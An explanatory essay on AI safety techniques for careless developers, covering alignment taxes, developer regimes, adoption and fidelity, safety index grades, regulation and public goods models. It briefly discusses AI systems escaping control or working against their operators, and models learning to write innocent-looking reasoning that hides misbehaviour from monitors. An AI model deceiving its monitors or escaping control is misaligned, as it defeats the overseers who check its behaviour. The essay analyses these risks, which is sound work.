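# Designing AI safety techniques for the least careful developers

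## What does it mean to design a safety technique for the least careful developer?

A safety technique is any step in training, testing or deploying an AI model that is meant to make harmful behaviour less likely. Many come from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including avoiding harm the developers did not foresee. Researchers normally report how well a new technique works when they carry it out in full. Other developers may rush it, do only half of it, or never hear of it. Designing for the least careful developer means judging a technique by what it achieves under these conditions, and reworking it to achieve more.

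"Careless" here describes developers who mean no harm, such as companies racing to catch up with a competitor, laboratories short of money and staff, and people who download a finished model and train it a little further. Malicious developers, who deliberately remove safeguards, call for different defences. A content filter that any user can switch off won't stop someone who wants it off, but it may do a lot of good where people never change the settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, notes that many users of downloadable models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

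Researchers could design a technique for the developer most likely to apply it well or for the one most likely to botch it. The right choice is not obvious, because a method that works very well at a leading company may be useless to everyone else.

### How developers make a model, and where safety comes in

Developers first collect vast amounts of text, images and code, then clean and filter the data. In pre-training, they run the model on it repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

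Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. This stage takes moderate computing power and a lot of human labour, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

A developer can then release the model by keeping the weights private and selling access through an app or an API, an interface that other software uses to send requests to the model. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. The most common way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The result is called a derivative model. The developer of the original model is "upstream",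 and whoever modifies or deploys it is "downstream".

Each stage has its own safety techniques. Before pre-training, developers can filter out material that teaches dangerous skills, such as certain virology papers. In post-training, they can reward harmless answers and train the model to withstand hostile prompts. Once the model is finished, they can put filters around it that block harmful requests and replies, or they can restrict what an AI agent (a model with tools and a goal) can access. If the model runs on their own servers, they can also watch for misuse after release.

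The stage at which a safety technique applies largely determines who can use it. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot filter its pre-training data. The upstream developer made that choice, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can revise it once the weights are public. The upstream developer can release a content filter alongside open weights but cannot make anyone run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates training-data filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

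### The alignment tax

Compared with leaving a system unaligned, using any of these techniques takes more money, effort or time, or lowers performance. Researchers call this difference the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021.

The usual breakdown of alignment taxes comes from Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote while leading alignment work at OpenAI. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. *Three kinds of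 competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already made nearly the same distinctions by asking whether a safe system can compete on performance, cost and date of arrival.

Performance taxes are the easiest to put a number on. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores Z′, which is lower, there is a tax on that capability. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Let J_r be performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ the weights before safety training and θ the weights after it. The change is then

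Δ_r = J_r(θ) − J_r(θ₀)

and any negative value is a safety tax, equal to the size of the drop. Leike prefers a unit closer to money: how much extra computing the aligned model needs, at the time of answering, to climb back to Z. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the extra computing comes to 30%. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which counts the first of the four answers as extra.)

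This tax can be negative, in which case developers need little persuading to adopt the method. OpenAI used post-training to teach InstructGPT, an early model, to follow instructions. People who compared outputs on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a base GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The training did lower the model's scores on some tests of question answering and translation, but mixing pre-training data back in recovered most of the loss.

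Work on reasoning models has reopened the question. The same paper on distribution-grounded refinement cites work from 2025 in which safety training disrupted a model's reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, links the measured losses to particular training and evaluation methods and cautions against assuming the losses are unavoidable. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as automated researchers had improved scores on safety benchmarks while preserving capability, and that their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic was reporting on its own work, and it remains unclear whether a hurried team elsewhere could get the same result.

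Leike roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT was between 5 and 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. More importantly for careless developers, he said that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, so it is proportionally larger for a small project. A pipeline that adds 10% to the cost of a $100 million model would double the cost of a $10 million one.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows what training costs at the modest end. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with 47 days for pre-training and 9 for post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million. In post-training, the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 1.49 million chip-hours for the final runs of the whole series, and roughly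 13.2 million when development and data generation are included. (The ratio is rough because the totals cover kinds of chip that are not directly comparable.) A safety technique with its own settings to tune adds to the trial runs as well as the final run.

The time-to-deployment tax can shrink with practice. Leike describes seven sequential steps, from collecting prompts to human evaluation, each of which usually needs some iteration and debugging. OpenAI took about nine months to complete these steps for GPT-3, but later needed about three to produce a pretty good model because it could reuse data and code. Leike warns that this time saving lasts only as long as the old techniques work on new models.

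Which tax matters most depends on what the developer lacks. A developer short of money is hurt most by the development tax, which it must pay before the model has earned anything, and then by any performance tax that takes the form of extra computing on every answer. A developer short of staff also struggles with the development tax, but because of the labour involved. It can rent chips by the hour, but it needs people to build the feedback pipeline, run it and notice when it goes wrong. A developer short of time is hurt most by delay. Kokotajlo gives an extreme case, in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that it settles who controls the future. In that case, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses.

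Performance taxes matter to anyone who sells in a crowded market. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive because API customers can switch easily. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he grants that other things differed too.

People who fine-tune somebody else's model fit this scheme less well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. In a project that small, the main burden of using a safety technique may be finding out that it exists.

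### Four regimes of caution

Whether a developer accepts a given tax also depends on how much it cares about safety. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities into four regimes. He was writing about catastrophic misalignment, in which very capable AI systems work against the people running them.

- In the safety case regime, the developer is so cautious that if every developer followed suit, the overall risk from AI would be minimal. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) Shlegeris translates this into a chance below 1% that the developer's AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and below 5% if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures.
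- A rushed reasonable developer would like to be careful but is in a huge hurry, so it is much less able to implement measures properly or to err on the side of caution.
- A rushed unreasonable developer is incompetent at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the existential war regime, the developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as an AI takeover, and it accepts risks accordingly.

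Shlegeris thinks that competition will probably rule out the safety case standard, and he expects the riskier regimes. His complaint is that a variety of safety thinking and planning nevertheless assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead, and he wants more work, at the margin, on the pessimistic scenarios. He gives no count of research projects to support this, so it stands as the impression of someone who works in the field. His reason for worrying about careless developers is separate. If many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, he considers it very likely that at least some of them will be careless about misalignment, and he finds it plausible that a single clear leader would be careless too. (Most of the post is advice to the few worried employees whom such a company might have.)

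These regimes describe companies at or near the frontier, not hobbyists with downloaded models. But the distinction between reasonable and unreasonable developers in a hurry is useful well beyond the frontier. The reasonable developer will use a technique if it is quick, though they may not complete it, while the unreasonable one will use it only if it requires almost nothing of them.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, later graded scenarios by political will and the time available for safety work. Plan A has ten years and strong international cooperation. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C has a leading company's head start of two to nine months, and Plan D has a small internal team with limited computing power. A technique that takes a year to get working is therefore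 useful only under Plans A and B.

### Effect, adoption and fidelity

One way to compare techniques across such different developers is to multiply three numbers:

benefit = effect when fully applied × share of developers who adopt it × fidelity

Fidelity is how completely and correctly a developer carries out a technique as originally described. The term comes from research on health and social programmes. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll et al., 2007) cites a parent-training programme that improved parenting significantly when staff followed it closely, and much less when they did not.

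Public health also has a precedent for multiplying, the RE-AIM framework, which treats a programme's overall impact as the product of its reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction* applied it to a medical garment in Zambian health facilities, with scores of 88% for reach, 97% for effectiveness, 97% for adoption and 79% for implementation. Although each score is fairly high, their product is 65%, and including maintenance could lower it further.

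For AI, the link between a technique's burden on developers and its adoption so far rests mostly on informed opinion. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, expect developers to adopt a technique more readily when it is simple to implement and reduces general capability only slightly. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), a summary of plans for a responsible leading company, predicts that competitors who are racing hard will use an alignment solution only if its burden is low enough. It also raises the fidelity problem, since competitors may fail to implement the techniques a leader gives them. The roadmap itself flags this last argument as potentially self-serving.

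Here is an invented example. Method A cuts risk by 80% when a developer applies it in full, but it is expensive and fiddly, so only 20% of careless developers adopt it, and they manage half fidelity. Method B cuts risk by just 30%, but 90% of careless developers adopt it, at 90% fidelity. A leader would apply either one at 90% adoption and 90% fidelity. (For a single company, read adoption as the share of its models that get the treatment.)

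| | Effect when fully applied | Adoption | Fidelity | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, careless developers | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Method B, careless developers | 30% | 90% | 90% | about 24% |
| Method A, leader | 80% | 90% | 90% | about 65% |
| Method B, leader | 30% | 90% | 90% | about 24% |

Method B reduces risk three times as much as A among careless developers, but A reduces it well over twice as much as B at the leader, so the ranking depends on where the risk comes from. If risks simply add up, which is open to dispute, and careless developers account for a share w of the total, then A removes 8w + 65(1 − w) per cent of the total and B removes about 24% whatever w is. The two are equal when w is about 0.71. With these numbers, someone who attributes more than 71% of the risk to careless developers should prefer B, and someone who attributes less should prefer A.

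Another option is to simplify A. If 60% of careless developers then adopted it, still at half fidelity, it would match B among them and keep its full advantage at the leader. Designing for careless developers can mean simplifying stronger methods as well as looking for weaker, less demanding ones.

Treating fidelity as a simple multiplier assumes that half a technique gives half the benefit, and evidence from other fields suggests this doesn't always hold. *The World Starts With Me*, an evaluation of a sex education programme in Ugandan schools, found that the significant effects disappeared in schools that taught seven or fewer of the fourteen lessons. On two measures, pupils in those schools did worse than pupils who had not had the programme, though the evidence for this reversal is thin because there were only three such schools. *Implementation effectiveness, barriers, and real-world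 outcomes of neuromuscular training programs* (2026) reports that exercise programmes to protect female athletes from knee injuries require at least two sessions a week, rather than giving a benefit that rises steadily with each session, though few studies had tested several frequencies.

AI safety techniques may have thresholds of this kind. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering the pre-training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. They also describe a study in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suggest that filtering may depend on the details of implementation, but a precise comparison isn't possible because developers publish too little about what they filtered. If Method A had a threshold anywhere above half fidelity, its benefit among careless developers would be zero instead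 of 8%.

Adoption, fidelity and the risk left for a technique to remove may also be correlated. The 20% of careless developers who adopt a demanding method are probably the most careful of the group. If their models were already the safest, the 8% estimate is too high.

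## Who are the less careful developers, and what do they do about safety now?

A developer may neglect safety because it doesn't know what to do, because it is in a hurry or sees no need, or because it can't afford the work. Each reason is typical of a different group. People who fine-tune open-weight models mostly lack knowledge. Companies chasing the leaders lack time and sometimes the will, while small laboratories that train their own models lack staff and computing power. (A developer can belong to more than one group. A start-up might fine-tune somebody else's model this year and train its own the next.)

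### People who fine-tune open-weight models

This is by far the largest group. Its members often share their work on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced which model came from which, using the tags that uploaders attach. It counted about 191,000 links from a model to a fine-tuned version of it.

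That number misses a lot of fine-tuning. A model is linked to the one it was built from only if the uploader recorded it, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own customer service has no reason to publish the result. The number also includes versions that hardly anyone runs, since one enthusiast can upload dozens, and models that aren't chatbots. The model with the most direct descendants, FLUX.1-dev, generates images. Downloads give a better idea of what people use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads from Hugging Face, models with further pre-training for 16%, and quantised models (compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware) for 4%.

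Derivative models can have derivatives of their own. Laufer and colleagues describe 146 descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, spanning five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original, and only two of those, both fine-tuned, had descendants. The other 128 all descend from one of those two. If the people who made those two had accidentally damaged the safety training, up to 128 later models could have inherited the damage.

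Fine-tuners often don't know that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety training, and someone who tests only the new skill won't notice. It is hard to tell how many know this, but their documentation suggests that they spend little time on anything beyond the task at hand. Laufer and colleagues compared the model cards of derivative models with those of their parent models. Model cards are the pages on which developers describe a model's uses and risks. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained phrases such as "automatically generated".

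The licence also changed in 15% of some 320,000 links between parent and child models, usually from a restrictive one to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which forbids certain uses. Developers who replace it most often choose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which contains such terms. Laufer and colleagues suspect that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, though some uploaders may never have read the licence.

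Short model cards suggest that an upstream developer who puts safety instructions in the documentation can't count on them lasting even one generation, though a short card doesn't show that a model is unsafe. The automatic text is more encouraging, because people who might never have written a card got one anyway. It appears only in fine-tuned models and adapters (small trained add-ons), so the fine-tuning software probably generates it.

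### Fast followers

Fast followers reproduce the leaders' capabilities within months. They have engineers who can read the research and the chips to apply it, so ignorance is rarely their main problem.

There are few such companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine AI companies. The Institute picked them mainly for their position on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank well ahead of the others on safety. The other six (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) roughly stand in for the fast followers, though DeepSeek was outside the top ten at the time and the Institute also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

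A lack of time for safety work and a lack of will to do it can look the same from outside. The difference matters because a technique that saves time does little for a company that never planned to do the work. The Institute's comments on two of the companies suggest a lack of will. It found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI had published a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will identify and handle serious risks, but had no procedure for handling a release when a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds. The Institute says Mistral's leadership consistently plays down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismisses them.

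Fast followers' choices also affect the people who fine-tune their models. Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai all publish open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, warns that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to everything built on it. The developer of a closed model can fix such a flaw for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model helps only the people who install it.

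### Under-resourced laboratories

An under-resourced lab may be willing to make its models safe, but the people who would do the safety work are also trying to finish the training run. Even a modest project like Olmo 3 costs millions of dollars before any further safety work.

No one knows how many less careful developers there are. The main outside assessments of AI companies don't help answer this because they leave out small laboratories. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies largely by how capable their models are, and the nonprofit SaferAI covers only companies that have published a safety framework.

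Small laboratories would struggle to follow current ideas of good practice. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to attack their own model as a hostile user might before they release its weights, using malicious fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and several other methods. Developers should then measure the most dangerous things the model can do. Concordia AI and Z.ai also want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, and developers to retest the affected parts when the training data, post-training methods or the model's tools change materially. A company with a dedicated evaluation team can plan for this work, but a laboratory of ten people would have to stop doing something else.

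### Why one technique need not suit all three

People who fine-tune a model benefit from filtered pre-training data only if the model's original developer did the filtering. A fast follower can filter its own data, but it must decide to do so before pre-training starts, when it may be under pressure to begin. A small laboratory could easily train on a dataset that someone else had filtered, but might struggle to build and check the filter itself.

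Several kinds of developer can use a guard model, which is a second model that screens requests and replies. A fine-tuner can run one that the upstream developer has published. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, such tools help to prevent accidental misuse and give downstream developers a starting point for their own safety systems. A small laboratory can use a ready-made guard model instead of building its own, though it has to pay for the extra computing on every request. A fast follower could install one quickly if it wanted to.

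Organisational measures, such as appointing a senior risk officer or having internal auditors check safety decisions, might change what happens at a company where hundreds of people work on a release. They are irrelevant to one person working on a rented chip in their spare time.

A ready-made tool helps developers most when they lack knowledge or labour. It helps somewhat if a company is short of time, but very little if the company sees no problem to solve. A company that sees no problem will adopt a technique only if it requires no extra money or work, improves the product, or is compulsory.

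### What outside assessments find

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six categories. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance graded the companies from A+ to F against absolute standards, each in the categories they knew. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each category, then averaged the category grades.

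| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for current harms | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | No | No |
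| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The gap between the top three and the rest is widest in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders test before release. The top three each got a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four failed because they offered reviewers little or nothing to assess. In existential safety, which covers extreme risks from future systems, the highest grade was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed.

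In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. By this standard, the most careful company is much closer to the least careful than to 100%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

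They also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This would require no new ideas. Companies could gain the most from copying in governance, where the best existing commitments would together score 75%, against a median of 20%. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A hurried company could write an audit rule this month by copying another company's. In analysing and evaluating risk, even the best commitments would together score just 28%, against a median of 17%. One explanation that Stelling and colleagues offer is that governance can borrow from older industries, while the methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still under development.

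### How far to trust the ratings

The two assessments agree that Anthropic leads and that every developer falls short. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading.

Both also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. SaferAI's scores record whether a company has made a written commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety. Its index leaves out spending on protecting model weights from theft, for instance, because that information rarely becomes public. The five companies that answered the Institute's survey are also the five with the highest scores.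 Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a company's score, since it gives reviewers more to reward and is one of the 37 indicators. Some of the gap between Z.ai and DeepSeek may reflect differences in what they publish rather than in how careful they are.

Other indicators reflect the Institute's own views about AI, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could decline to endorse it and still test its models thoroughly.

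Mistral, which did not answer the survey, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards. A company can check what customers upload if they fine-tune only on its servers, but not if it publishes the weights. Publishing weights doesn't explain why Mistral came last, though. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish open models, and both got a C− for current harms, a category that draws heavily on benchmark tests of finished models. Mistral got an F, and the Institute describes its benchmark results as significantly worse than those of most competitors.

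That column also shows that a published framework can be weak evidence of how safe a developer is in practice. Meta and xAI have frameworks, yet they did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none. The reviewers based this on documented incidents as well as benchmarks. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children on a large scale, and Meta over its record on children's safety.

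### Evidence of care among the followers

Some of the low-ranked companies do more than their overall grades suggest. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers, and Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. DeepSeek, which failed overall, put its R1 reasoning model through peer review at the journal *Nature*. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite this as an example of good practice.

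Concordia AI and Z.ai's own *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is stronger evidence. Z.ai had no published safety framework at the Institute's cut-off date, but it co-wrote this one later in 2026. It covers what to do when the developer can't monitor use or withdraw a model after release, a problem that the leaders' frameworks largely avoid. Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to judge a model by what a skilled and well-funded user could turn it into, rather than by how it behaves as published. The same dangerous capability should therefore count as crossing a threshold sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

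The developer then places the model in one of three zones. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after tampering, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitor the effects. If the risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release. The remaining risk is hard to estimate because it depends on how well the safety training survives further training, and the usual tests can overstate how durable safeguards are.

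The two organisations cite Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Citing dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities can serve helpful and harmful ends, Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners, who tested it under controlled conditions. It then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If the account is accurate, this was more cautious than uploading the weights on the first day. But the account comes from Z.ai's own post on X, and Z.ai also co-wrote the document that praises the release. No outside assessment of the tests accompanies the account. The framework also consists of recommendations, so it doesn't show what Z.ai will do next time, when a competitor may be ahead.

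Concordia AI and Z.ai deliberately leave out loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's power to stop them, although this risk worries many alignment researchers. They do cover misuse and accidents, including the accidental weakening of safety training. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This reason only compares open release with closed release, so it doesn't imply that they consider open-weight models safe in this respect. The red lines they borrow from an earlier framework do include loss of control.

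The reasoning is defensible, but such evidence would be hard to collect. As the same document stresses, a developer that publishes weights can no longer see who runs the model, what they have changed or what goes wrong. Open release could plausibly increase the danger if fine-tuning accidentally weakens alignment and people then give the resulting models more tools and freedom, though nobody has shown that it does.

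The framework also requires little of the developers with the fewest resources. It applies to models near the frontier, and for releases well below that level it suggests simpler evaluations and self-governance by the community. This keeps the burden on small laboratories manageable, but it also means the framework offers little to someone who fine-tunes a small model and has never heard of it.

### Careful developers slip as well

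Anthropic comes first in both assessments, yet it has more than once made the basic mistake of accidentally training on its models' written reasoning. Developers check models' reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and for the check to work, training must not reward a model for how its reasoning looks. Otherwise the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Anthropic understood this rule and had the staff to follow it, but didn't implement it faithfully.

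Other lapses at the leading companies look more like decisions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." None of the nine companies ran trials with people to measure how much its flagship model helps them cause harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do.

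This last change narrows the gap between leaders and followers by letting leaders lower their standards. If each company may relax when its competitors do, the least careful competitor influences how careful the others have to be. Stelling and colleagues likewise worry that companies that measure their risk relative to competitors could all weaken their standards together. They also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Outsiders can't tell from such wording what a company would do, or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

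### Which developers the law reaches

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. As signed in 2025, the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. A small laboratory falls far below both thresholds. Olmo 3's 56-day training run used at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the compute threshold, assuming every chip ran at the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 throughout.

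A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives a reluctant developer a reason to keep its framework vague, since a company that promises little has few commitments to break.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including open-weight ones, to evaluate their models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a downstream developer becomes a provider once its changes significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.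 For Olmo 3, that would mean nearly 19 days on the same cluster. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples takes far less computing power than that, even if it ruins the safety training.

The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act alongside SB 53 as state laws that are in force or due to take effect. It gave its reviewers this list as background on what many of the nine companies must do. In China, national laws and local regulations bind the fast followers directly. The Institute thinks Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings largely reflect this regulation rather than independent leadership on safety, and it criticises both companies for leaving the most extreme risks to the government. Still, regulation may be the main reason a company that lacks the will to work on safety does any such work.

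Ordinary fine-tuners and small laboratories fall below California's thresholds, and the EU's rule on modification doesn't cover most fine-tuning. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore suggest that the platforms hosting models could check who downloads them and monitor how people use them. But they concede that the original developer's restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads a derivative model to these platforms.

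## Does overall safety depend on the least careful developer or on the leader?

Few laws apply to ordinary fine-tuners or small laboratories. This matters much less if the leading developers can protect everyone else. But if a single careless company can undo everyone else's work, excellent safety at the leading developers achieves little.

Economists study problems like this as public goods problems. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers AI safety in these terms. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefit, so it has a reason to do too little and rely on others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this to security, where a company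 gains when its competitors improve their practices but would rather not pay for improvements itself.

### Weakest link, best shot and sum

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Let xᵢ be what person i contributes and X what the whole community gets. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, so that X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer writes the weakest-link case as X = min xᵢ, so everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. In the best-shot case, X = max xᵢ, so only the largest contribution counts.

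Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with a city under attack. In the first, the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' efforts. In the second, the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, so the city's safety depends on the weakest link. In the third, the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

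Varian also worked out who ends up doing the work. Suppose that developer i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. Let F be the combined effort (the sum, the minimum or the maximum) and P(F) the chance that the system works. The developer then chooses xᵢ to maximise

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Say a careful company would supply 10 units of effort if everything depended on it, and a careless one would supply 6. When efforts add up, the careful company supplies all 10 and the careless one supplies nothing, because there is already more safety than it would have paid for. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case both supply 6, since anything the careful company does beyond that is wasted. (They could also get stuck at a lower level, with neither willing to move first, but Varian thinks it natural to expect the best of these outcomes.)

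Now suppose somebody invents a cheaper safety technique, and the careless company would supply 8 units instead of 6. In the weakest-link case, overall safety rises to 8. In the other two it doesn't change, because the careless company still leaves the work to the careful one. The value of designing for careless developers therefore depends heavily on which case applies. Real companies are unlikely to free ride this completely, since even a careless one has customers who complain when its product goes wrong. Varian notes that such an extreme result comes from the simple form of the model.

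The number of developers also matters. If their costs of doing safety work vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone with very low costs and someone with very high costs. Varian shows that adding developers therefore makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable when it depends on whoever makes the least effort.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested part of the theory on people. As predicted, they found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case. This is mildly good news about weakest links, because nobody gains by shirking if it makes everyone worse off.

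Competition may make careful developers less careful. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. A catastrophe hits everyone if the loosest player goes past some unknown threshold. Otherwise, looser players have a better chance of winning the market. A company that is stricter than its loosest competitor therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions until they match. All players end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. If a small technical edge is enough to decide the contest, they all drop their restrictions, even if they fear the catastrophe far more than they want the prize.

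When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, a race between two companies is the worst version of this game. With more competitors, slightly loosening safety standards is less likely to change who wins. This doesn't contradict Varian's result about the number of players, because Polborn holds the most reckless player's motives fixed, while a real newcomer might be more reckless than any existing player.

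AI companies have not all become equally lax about safety. The Future of Life Institute's grades range from C+ to F, which is hard to reconcile with Polborn's prediction. He assumes that restrictions only weaken a product, but some customers will pay for an AI model that behaves reliably. The leading companies' promises to pause depend on what competitors do, which fits his theory better.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

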